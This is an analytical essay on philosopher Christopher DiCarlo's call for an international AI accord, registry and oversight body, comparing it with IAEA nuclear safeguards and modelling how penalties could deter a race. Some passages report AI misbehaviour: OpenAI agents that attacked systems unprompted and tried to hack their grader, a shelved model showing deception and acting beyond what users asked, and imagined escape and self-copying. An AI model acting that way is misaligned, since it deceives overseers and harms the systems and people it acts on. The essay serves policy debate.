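# Christopher DiCarlo's proposals for international AI governance and oversight

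## Who is Christopher DiCarlo, and why does he think AI needs international rules?

Christopher DiCarlo is a Canadian philosopher and educator who argues that the world needs binding international rules for advanced artificial intelligence before anyone builds it. He is a senior researcher and ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a UK-based organisation that works on AI risk and governance, and the author of *Building a God: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It* (2025). He wants an international agreement on powerful AI, a record of who is developing what, and a supervising body that can punish those who break the rules. He says he drafted a first version of that agreement in the 1990s.

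### Career and the OSTOK project

DiCarlo taught critical thinking before he turned to AI policy. He founded a consultancy, Critical Thinking Solutions, wrote a popular book called *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, and is ethics chair of the Canadian Mental Health Association. He told the writer Scott Douglas Jacobsen in a 2024 interview that he had meant to spend the rest of his life promoting critical thinking in education. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT, which led him to believe that very powerful AI was perhaps four years away, rather than the at least forty that he and others had assumed.

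In the 1990s, DiCarlo tried to launch the OSTOK project to build what he calls an "inference machine", a computer that would draw conclusions from existing information better than people can. He reasoned that people build telescopes to see distant things and microscopes to see small ones, so they could also build a big brain to think. He hoped the machine would help cure cancer, beat Alzheimer's disease and make sense of climate change. Bernstein's *Building a God*, a write-up of a talk that borrows the title of DiCarlo's book, gives the project's full name as the Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge and places the work in DiCarlo's doctoral years. DiCarlo took the idea to academics and politicians, who all liked it, but nobody funded it.

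OSTOK therefore stayed a plan, and DiCarlo can't cite it as engineering experience. It matters to his later views because it made him think early about what could go wrong. He concluded that if such a machine was possible, somebody with more money would eventually build it. He wrote an article for an engineering journal on the need to "box" it, or seal it off so that it could not escape and do harm, and he drafted his accord.

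Jacobsen's interview is the best evidence of what DiCarlo thinks, because it prints his answers at length. He also outlined his book there: three chapters on the history, benefits and harms of AI, then three on what readers can do about it, starting with critical thinking and ethical reasoning. That outline is closer to a primer for citizens than to a treaty proposal. His 2025 essay in Humanist Perspectives, *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, makes the case more forcefully. According to its last note, however, he ran the second part, which covers AI, through Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to blend his style with those of Carl Sagan and Christopher Hitchens. The essay is still fair evidence of his positions, though not a reliable record of his exact words. Bernstein's notes, taken at a talk to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara, are entirely second-hand.

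### What he means by AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can think and learn across most fields at least as well as people do. DiCarlo uses the term inconsistently. In the essay, he describes AGI as reasoning as flexibly as a human but thousands of times faster. In the interview, he told Jacobsen it would be superior to humans "in every way", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He doesn't define superintelligence, but says it would be to us as we are to ants and would look godlike, which explains the title of his book.

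He expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. Once AGI exists, in his view, its makers will no longer know how to improve it, so they will let it improve itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The essay cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction of AGI by 2028 and adds that superintelligence could follow within a year.

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values and intentions. DiCarlo treats it as the first of several defences. If developers cannot align a system, he asks whether they can control it or, failing that, at least contain it. To show why alignment is hard, he borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI told to make paperclips as efficiently as possible. When the AI runs short of raw material, it identifies people as a source of more. It is following a clear instruction, but its makers forgot to rule out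 harmful ways of carrying it out.

### The argument from the race and from uncertainty

DiCarlo's case for international rules begins with competition. He argues that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lead that nobody can close, because the machine can show its owners how to build the next one. He takes this point from the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. The lead is 500,000 years in the essay but 50 years in Bernstein's notes of the talk, and neither figure is reliable. The argument only requires competitors to believe that the lead would be decisive. Even if they see the danger, a company that believes this will not slow down while a rival might overtake it, and a government will not slow down because it fears China or, in China's case, the United States.

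DiCarlo likes the idea of developers stopping at narrow tools, each excellent at one job, which he calls "AGI angels". But he doubts this limit would last, because sooner or later somebody will want to combine the tools into a single godlike system.

DiCarlo also bases his case on uncertainty. He repeatedly told Jacobsen that "nobody knows" whether the machine will comply, turn violent or become conscious, or even which technical route will lead to it. He places himself between the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees nothing to worry about, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and he rejects the label of doomsayer. The only figure he offers is a 5 to 20% likelihood of "harm to humankind", which he presents as the combined result of all the estimates and forecasts. He does not give a source or a time period for this figure, or say how severe the harm would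 be.

That last omission matters more than the missing citation, because a 5% chance of serious economic disruption and a 5% chance of extinction call for quite different rules. DiCarlo moves between "nasty stuff" and existential risk without saying so. It is also somewhat inconsistent to say that nobody knows and then give a range. His better argument doesn't need the number. If the outcome is unknown and the worst case is very bad, it makes sense to act as though the worst case could happen.

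DiCarlo wants public rules for AI partly because he thinks mistakes with it cannot be corrected. He says "you don't get a second chance", because a machine that escaped its makers would already be far ahead of anyone trying to stop it. In Bernstein's notes he takes a milder view, that the best hope is a survivable disaster which serves as a warning. These views are consistent only if the warning comes from a system weak enough to stop, and nobody can arrange that in advance. The harm would also cross borders. He imagines a system that gets loose and shuts down electrical grids or copies itself across networks. Many of the people affected would never have heard of the project or had a vote on it. So, apart from safety, he wants public rules because a handful of firms is making a decision that he thinks belongs to everyone.

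From these premises he concludes that the rules must be international and must be in place before a mistake happens, because the mistake could not be undone and rules in only one country would let another take the lead. Much of this is coherent, but the race premise also makes an international agreement harder to achieve. If the first to reach AGI wins everything, states have a strong reason to stay out of an agreement, or to join it and cheat. DiCarlo partly concedes this in the essay, where he observes that the powerful seldom restrain themselves voluntarily.

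### The pause letter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and, according to Bernstein, so did DiCarlo. Bernstein adds that development accelerated instead.

That result was predictable from DiCarlo's own reasoning, because the letter bound nobody and any company that stopped would have had to rely on its competitors' goodwill. Signing still made sense as publicity. He describes his job at Convergence Analysis as raising awareness, or banging "this gong as loudly as possible", because people cannot vote on a danger they have not heard of. In 2024 he estimated that only about 400 people were working to raise the alarm.

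Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since raised a different objection to the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good point about alignment research, but it has less force against DiCarlo, who wanted the time mainly for negotiating rules, which diplomats can begin without a dangerous model.

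### Will the leading companies slow down?

DiCarlo's claim that "nobody's putting the brakes on" was easy to defend in 2024. Two years later it needs more care.

Many employees of leading AI companies share DiCarlo's first premise, and they know the AI race much better than he does. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

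Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It is nearly 4,000 words long, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). In it, Amodei says explicitly that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

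On its face this refutes DiCarlo: the head of a leading company wants to ease off. The detail of the plan is less of a refutation. It has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents | Each company; Anthropic commits to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
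| Global coordination | Agreement with authoritarian governments, so far as possible, with attention to checking compliance | The US and other democratic governments |

Anthropic promises to let inspectors in even if its competitors don't, but the limits on speed would come only in the second step, when competitors would accept them too. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. He does not propose that Anthropic slow down alone, and DiCarlo could have used his plan as an illustration.

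Other executives supported the essay to differing degrees. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), a hostile commentary by a veteran AGI researcher, describes Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having "co-signed" it, though "backed" would be more accurate. The Associated Press article *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right", and that Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman went furthest. He said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be and accepted that safety measures have significant costs, and OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he also said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin.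 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown and argued that each company should set its own pace, which is enough to keep the other companies under pressure.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions Anthropic's motives, pointing out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. Karpf allows that the chief executive's concern may be sincere, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, as does DiCarlo.

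The clearest evidence for DiCarlo's view came from the White House. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Vice President JD Vance acknowledged risks but said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the resistance to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided. DiCarlo had predicted this before the 2024 election, when he told Jacobsen that a Trump government would open the floodgates on AI to stay ahead of China. He was less right that both sides of the race are equally stubborn, at least if one accepts *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), which contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with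 Xi Jinping's position. Goertzel, however, reports that Beijing denounced Amodei's essay as fearmongering.

According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). No law or treaty forced the decision, and OpenAI made it while competing with other AI companies, so competition does not always override caution.

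The interruption was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next model, is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement and between two and seven weeks after the shelved model would have come out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model. OpenAI had declined to sell one system but kept building better ones, and the building worries DiCarlo because a machine could escape its makers without ever being on sale. His claim holds up best in a narrower form than he gives it: a leading company will withhold a product it thinks unsafe, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had committed to letting a competitor get ahead.

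## What would his agreement and oversight body do?

DiCarlo described his 1990s draft of the accord to Jacobsen in only a few sentences. He wrote it for "either the UN or some independent organization". Under the draft, developers would register "who's doing what and where", act openly and answer for their actions. An oversight body could "exact punishment", and it could "pull the plug" if a group, agency, company or country went "too far too fast".

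DiCarlo's own account is the main evidence for that draft. His 2025 book includes an accord, in an appendix titled "Constitutional Accord on the Global Risk of Artificial Intelligence", and another appendix is titled "Global Registry of Current AI Development and Deployment". He doesn't tell Jacobsen how the published accord relates to the draft. He may also leave questions open in an interview that he settles in a formal text.

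The publisher's description of the book presents his main ideas as questions about whether the UN should develop a "Charter or Accord" for all its members to sign, and whether governments should set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The podcast host Mitch Joel sums up the proposal as an AI "Geneva Conventions", or something like the IAEA. The Geneva comparison is loose because those treaties, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, leave governments to punish offenders, whereas DiCarlo wants an international body to do it.

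DiCarlo's idea has been fairly stable since 2016, when he called for an international body to regulate AI development and asked who should sit on it and why. *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025) again addresses global governance and adds ethical training and public awareness.

### What a registry entry could record

DiCarlo does not tell Jacobsen what a developer would have to record. Some of his colleagues at Convergence Analysis have worked this out in detail, though for national governments rather than an international body. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central, confidential database of the most capable models. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote it, had already argued for the idea in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). DiCarlo did not write either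 document, so they only illustrate what his registry could look like.

An entry would identify the company and give an emergency contact. It would describe the model's size and general design, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and the amount, type and origin of its training data. The developer would also report its security measures, any test results, the model's purpose and how it monitors the model after release. The entry would also state whether outsiders can download the model, which matters because a company cannot withdraw a dangerous model once others have copies. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year.

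To keep thousands of harmless systems out of the database, McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers register a model if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- The model uses at least 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, each time it runs.
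- Training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk field or has made dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

DiCarlo worries most about the last field. The numbers are only examples, chosen to exclude every model released before January 2024, and the authors expect regulators to keep revising them because developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. An international accord would have the same problem, and revising the limit would be harder if it were written into the treaty, because every change would need a new round of diplomacy. The oversight body would therefore probably need authority to change the limit.

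| | DiCarlo's accord, as he describes it to Jacobsen | The registry of McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The UN or an independent body | Each national government |
| When developers register | Not specified | Before public release |
| Who sees the entries | Not specified, though he wants transparency | Approved officials; the public can only check whether a model is registered |
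| Permission to build | The body can halt a project | No licence required |
| Penalties | "Punishment" of an unspecified kind | Fines linked to turnover; businesses must check that the models they use are registered |

The most important difference is timing. A company could train a model and use it internally for months before it had to register it, and would never have to register a model it didn't release. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its developers lose control of it during testing or somebody steals it. They think governments should eventually collect information during development too, as American regulators do when they require companies to register new drugs before clinical trials. They start with release because the information is more reliable by then and there is less paperwork. Registering models at release is sensible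 for a first national registry, but too late for DiCarlo, who fears that a machine could escape while its makers are still working on it.

DiCarlo also asks for transparency without saying who should have access to the information. His colleagues at Convergence want to keep most registry entries secret because the locations of data centres would help saboteurs, and details of a model's design could help competitors and speed up the race. They are right that publishing everything would be a mistake. But a secret international registry would require American and Chinese developers to give their most valuable information to an organisation that employs people from both countries, and persuading them to do that might be harder than agreeing on the form.

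### Penalties, public pressure and force

In a January 2025 interview with DataCamp, an online training company, DiCarlo said he wants the accord to balance "autonomy", which leaves people free to run their own affairs, with "paternalism", which restricts them for their own good. This framing makes his case look harder than it is. Paternalism is controversial because it overrides people's choices about their own lives, such as whether to smoke. But a company that trains a dangerous model puts everyone else at risk, and even people who dislike paternalism usually accept rules against endangering others.

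He also wants rules that fit together from the local level up to the international one. The Convergence registry offers a practical way to do this. Governments could start with national registries that ask for the same information, then recognise each other's entries, and eventually share a single registry. Companies would have a reason to support this because they would avoid filling in a different form for every country. But it would not produce a body that can stop a project, because countries can share a database without giving anyone power over their companies.

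DiCarlo's case for penalties follows the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that agreements are worth little unless some power can punish those who break them. Hobbes had in mind a sovereign ruling over citizens. Countries have no such ruler, and Hobbes himself described kings as permanently armed against one another. Countries still keep many treaties because each wants the others to keep them too. That works when cheating gains little and the parties will deal with each other again. If the first to build AGI wins everything, they may not deal with each other again, so DiCarlo has a better reason than most treaty advocates to insist on penalties.

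DiCarlo also wants the public to vote for politicians who understand AI, and he sees boycotts as a way to put pressure on companies. A boycott can hurt a company that sells subscriptions, but it won't affect a military laboratory, and DiCarlo told Jacobsen that defence agencies are in the race too. McKernon and colleagues propose a stronger form of commercial pressure. Businesses would face fines for using a model that should have been on the registry but wasn't, so they would avoid it whether or not they cared about AI safety. Even this works only on a developer that needs customers, and one that expects its AI to improve itself and pull far ahead may be willing to do without them for a while.

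DiCarlo doubts the UN has the "teeth" to enforce an accord. He gives the example of Vladimir Putin using AGI against Ukraine's power grid and, citing Yudkowsky, says military force might be the only option. He was voicing a worry in conversation. A policy would need rules on who could order an attack, on what evidence and against which targets.

The example is also a poor test of the accord. If Putin already has AGI, the registry and the oversight body have failed, leaving a war between countries. Russia could veto any use of force put to the UN Security Council. It also has nuclear weapons, so bombing its data centres might cause a catastrophe as bad as the one the attackers hoped to prevent. Force is a more realistic threat against weak countries, but the leading developers are not based there.

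A body independent of the UN would avoid the veto, but it would have only the powers that its members chose to lend it. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* similarly says that enforcement authority is hard to establish either inside or outside the UN. DiCarlo's proposals are vague, but the paper adds that calls for international AI governance seldom include specifics.

### An imagined violation

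Suppose the accord exists and its members have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁸ operations. A company in a member country secretly starts a run three times that size. The company and the limit are invented, but working through the example shows how much of the system DiCarlo has described in his interviews.

**Registration.** DiCarlo says the company must register, but not whether it must do so when it plans the training run, starts it or releases the model, or whether a military project would have to register too. He also sets no threshold for registration. He told Jacobsen that people should learn about FLOPS, the number of operations a computer performs per second. A limit on training has to count total operations instead, because a company could stay within a per-second limit by using slower machines for longer.

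**Detection.** Suppose the company files a registry entry that understates its training run. DiCarlo's demand for transparency would not expose this. Somebody would have to check, but he names no inspectors and gives nobody a right to enter a data centre. He asks whether controlling advanced chips would reveal what developers are doing, and answers "Maybe yes, maybe no". The twice-yearly updates in the Convergence registry would not be enough either, since a run lasting a few months could begin and end between two of them. Accidents might reveal the false entry, but Carnegie Council notes that no comprehensive international registry tracks AI incidents.

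**Judgment.** Suppose an employee reports the company, and it replies that it ran three separate experiments, each within the limit. Someone must then decide whether three linked runs count as one. DiCarlo's phrase "too far too fast" conveys his concern, but a tribunal could not apply it. He doesn't say whether scientists or diplomats would decide, how they would vote, or whether the company's home country could block the decision. He also doesn't say how the body would be funded. If most of the budget came from the United States and China, either could weaken the body by withholding its share, and both have leading developers to protect.

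**Appeal.** DiCarlo does not discuss appeals with Jacobsen, though delay could do the most damage at this stage. If the company may keep training while it appeals, it can finish the model before anyone rules. If it must stop first, a mistaken accusation could cost it a fortune and let a competitor overtake it. It would be safer to freeze the run at once, hold a hearing within days and compensate the company if the accusation proved false. This would add to the funding needed for oversight.

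**Penalty.** DiCarlo gives the body the power to punish the company and to shut its system down, but does not say how it would use either power. McKernon and colleagues would fine a company a share of its annual turnover, or a fixed sum for each day it failed to comply. The past fines they cite, against Pfizer, Meta and Volkswagen, were roughly 2 to 5% of annual turnover. An international body could announce such a fine, but it would need the company's home government to collect the money and to cut power to the data centre. If that government had approved the run, the body would be left with sanctions or the military force DiCarlo mentioned.

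### Would a penalty deter anyone?

A simple example from game theory helps show what the penalty would have to achieve. The example is not DiCarlo's, and its numbers are invented. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers represent how much each developer values the result, with A's number first in each cell.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
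| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now add an oversight body that punishes any racer it catches. On average, racing costs a developer the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Restraint pays only if that figure is greater than 1:

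chance of detection × penalty > 1

With a penalty of 5, the body must detect more than 20% of violations. This is encouraging for DiCarlo's proposal, because inspectors who caught one violation in four would meet that threshold.

His winner-take-all premise changes the result. Suppose racing alone wins 100 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. A developer whose rival holds back now gains 97 by racing instead of holding back too. A penalty of 5 cannot deter it even if detection is certain, because racing still leaves it with 95, compared with 3 for holding back. The penalty would have to be more than 97 with certain detection, and more than 485 if the body caught only one violation in five. A developer with an unbeatable lead might also refuse to pay.

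If the chance of detection is above 20%, the small penalty of 5 deters a developer from racing against a rival that is already racing, because racing then gains it only 1. But each developer still wants to race if the other holds back. The likely result is that one developer races alone, which is not what DiCarlo wants from an accord.

Whether a penalty deters cheating therefore depends heavily on how valuable developers think the prize is. If they think racing alone is worth 5 rather than 100, the gain from cheating is 2, and a penalty of 5 deters them once the chance of detection passes 40%. DiCarlo's warnings that nobody could ever catch up with the winner may persuade governments to sign an accord, but developers who believe them would also think cheating is worth almost any fine.

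Stopping a project early is more promising than a fine because it takes away the prize. Suppose a developer racing for a payoff of 100 gets nothing if the body halts its project. To make racing worth less than the 3 the developer would get from restraint, the body would have to stop more than 97% of such projects, which is a very demanding standard. But stopping projects helps even when the threat of it deters nobody. A body that halted 90% of illegal projects would not deter this developer, but nine out of ten of those projects would never be finished, while a fine would come after the machine already existed. If DiCarlo is right about the race, his oversight body should put most of its effort into stopping projects early. For that, developers would have to register before training begins, and inspectors would have to find a secret run in time to stop it.

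## How far does the comparison with nuclear governance hold?

DiCarlo uses the IAEA as his model for a body that could find and stop dangerous projects. In a footnote to his Humanist Perspectives essay, he asks for an international regulator "similar in scope to how the IAEA works with nuclear weaponry". The podcast host Andrew Keen draws the same comparison in his summary of DiCarlo's appearance on Keen On America. DiCarlo doesn't say in the essay which of the agency's powers he would copy.

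DiCarlo argues that nuclear treaties were "born not from trust but from recognition that survival depends on restraint". He is right about trust, since countries that trusted each other would not need inspectors. But they did need to believe in the danger, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody doubted it. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. AI systems have done more alarming things since then, but governments still disagree about how bad the worst case is, and a treaty based on fear for human survival requires them to roughly agree on this.

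In 2024 DiCarlo gave Jacobsen a different explanation of why nuclear technology had stayed under control. He credited mutually assured destruction, the expectation that any country launching a nuclear attack would be destroyed in return, and did not mention inspectors. The two explanations are compatible if deterrence restrains the countries that have nuclear weapons and inspection stops other countries from getting them, which is roughly how the system works. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and the IAEA inspects mainly to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them. An AI agency designed on the same lines would inspect Canada closely but leave the United States and China, the countries DiCarlo most needs to restrain, largely alone.

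Deterrence probably wouldn't work in the AI race DiCarlo describes either. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that has been attacked can still strike back. In DiCarlo's race the loser can never catch up, so it might be unable to strike back, and the threat of retaliation might not deter a machine that had escaped its makers. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better nuclear precedent for the two leading countries than the IAEA. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites.

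### Weapons wait, but AI may not

DiCarlo himself sees a large difference between the two technologies. "AI is nothing like nukes", he told Jacobsen, because nuclear weapons are "dormant things" that people have to operate. In a summary, Keen takes this to mean that AI could destroy humanity without anyone deciding to use it.

A trained model in storage is a file, as inert as a warhead in a bunker. The two differ once a developer runs the model, connects it to other computers and lets it pursue a task. The OpenAI agents that Amodei says attacked computer systems without being asked were running this way.

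IAEA inspectors check whether nuclear material has been diverted from peaceful uses, such as fuelling a power station. They don't have to decide whether uranium is dangerous. DiCarlo fears that a company doing ordinary commercial AI research could lose control of its own product, even if nobody diverted it to another use. His inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a system was safe, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

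Inspectors would also have less time. Unlike plutonium in a sealed store, an AI system that can act or copy itself may not stay where it is while diplomats argue about it.

### How the IAEA checks on countries

An earlier, failed attempt at nuclear control was closer to DiCarlo's accord than the IAEA is. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over nuclear technology, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union blocked the plan, as Backovsky and Bryson recall in *Going Nuclear?*, which defends the nuclear comparison. President Eisenhower suggested a more modest agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and governments founded it as the IAEA in 1957. Its statute, which Fisher (2023) quotes, lets it apply safeguards (its system of checks) to a country's nuclear activities at that country's request. The NPT later obliged members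 without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but countries choose whether to join the treaty and can leave it.

A full safeguards agreement works in five steps:

1. **Declaration.** The country tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it.
2. **Accounting.** Each site keeps a ledger. The material there at the start of a period, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal what is there at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, inspectors should find 90 kg. If they find 84 kg, someone has to explain the missing 6 kg.
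3. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit, measure and take samples. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the agency must verify both that a declaration is correct and that it is complete. The second is harder, because inspectors are looking for things that nobody has told them about. Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access for this purpose.
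4. **Finding.** The agency first asks the country to clear up any discrepancy. If it cannot, the inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board of Governors. The board consists of 35 countries, and it decides whether the country has broken its agreement.
5. **Referral.** The board calls on the country to put things right and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

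The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the statute says "shall" at every stage, so on paper each report must lead to the next. Punishment is optional. According to Fisher, the board can suspend or end the agency's technical help to a country, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

DiCarlo's registry corresponds to the declaration, and the IAEA's procedures would fill several of the gaps he leaves after that by specifying who inspects, who judges and in what order. None of the five steps includes an equivalent of the power to "pull the plug".

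### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. Within a year, inspectors found inconsistencies that suggested the country had undeclared plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. They asked for more information and for access to two sites that seemed to be connected with storing nuclear waste, but North Korea refused to let them in.

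In February 1993 the director general demanded a special inspection, the agency's strongest tool for getting into sites a country has not opened to it. North Korea refused that too. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The director general told the Council that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions.

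A bargain slowed the programme. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. According to a United Nations account, North Korea would freeze its existing nuclear programme and eventually dismantle the frozen plants. The IAEA would verify the freeze. The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after about eight years, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that the NPT no longer bound it. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, and North Korea tested another in 2009, as the International Peace Institute (2010) recounts. In September 2020 IAEA members were still passing resolutions about North Korea's safeguards agreement.

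The inspectors in North Korea did their job well. They detected a false declaration, reported it through the proper channels and later monitored a freeze that meaningfully delayed the nuclear programme. Other countries then failed to make North Korea comply. The first nuclear test came thirteen years after the inspectors' finding. DiCarlo thinks superintelligence could follow AGI within a year, so he cannot count on having nearly that long.

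The NPT's exit clause is another warning for anyone drafting an AI accord. North Korea used it after being caught cheating. A similar clause in an AI accord would let a country stay in while it was behind and leave when it was about to win. The drafters would need to slow and penalize withdrawal, perhaps by requiring any country that left to give up the chips it had obtained as a member.

### The veto

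More recently, Iran has shown how allies on the Security Council can protect a country from sanctions. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and a year later it called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report the matter to the Council. Al-Monitor (2026) names the three opponents as Russia, China and Niger. A further Al-Monitor report describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. In 2023, Afina and Lewis had counted Iran among the agency's successes "thus far", a judgement that these events have undermined.

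The five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto a binding resolution, are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Two of them, the United States and China, are also home to the leading AI developers. If an AI agency with the IAEA's structure found that an American company had broken the accord, it would report the breach to the Council, where the United States could veto the penalty. China could do the same for a Chinese company.

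Copying the IAEA would not supply the "teeth" that DiCarlo thinks the UN lacks, because the IAEA relies on the UN for its serious penalties. The IAEA's board can itself withdraw technical help, which matters to a country that wants help with its reactors. The same penalty would have little effect on the leading AI countries, because they wouldn't need an agency's technical advice.

Copying the IAEA would still have some value. Backovsky and Bryson attribute the agency's success to its technical skill, its legitimacy and a secretariat partly protected from politics. They cite the director general Mohamed ElBaradei, who in 2003 opposed the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. This showed independence, although it did not prevent the American invasion. An AI agency with the same standing could establish facts that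 governments would find hard to dismiss, such as whether a rival had stopped a training run. That could calm a race driven partly by guesses about what the other side is doing, even if the agency never punished anyone.

### Are chips the new uranium?

Authorities can only establish facts about AI if they have something to inspect. DiCarlo said "maybe yes, maybe no" about whether chips could be controlled like uranium and plutonium. He told Jacobsen that if authorities know where those materials are and where they are going, they have a good idea of "who's up to what".

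Afina and Lewis think the comparison does not hold. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and even tiny traces of these can reveal a secret programme. AI is mostly software with a vast range of ordinary uses, and developers increasingly publish their models for anyone to download. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, draws a similar contrast in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). She writes that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology and more embedded in commerce, that its output is hard to verify, and that capabilities spread easily once they are in software.

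The biggest problem with the nuclear comparison is that AI models can be copied. The IAEA's accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. An agency therefore could not track finished models the way the IAEA tracks plutonium. It would have to focus on the period before a model is finished, when the developer still needs a very large number of chips.

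AI's many commercial uses are a weaker objection to the comparison. Backovsky and Bryson note that the IAEA already deals with nuclear technology in energy, medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, and audits private installations. An inspectorate doesn't have to watch every user of a technology if only a few can use it dangerously.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, has the best reply to the claim that AI is intangible. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that frontier AI depends on a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the leading chips. The chips go into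 data centres that use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

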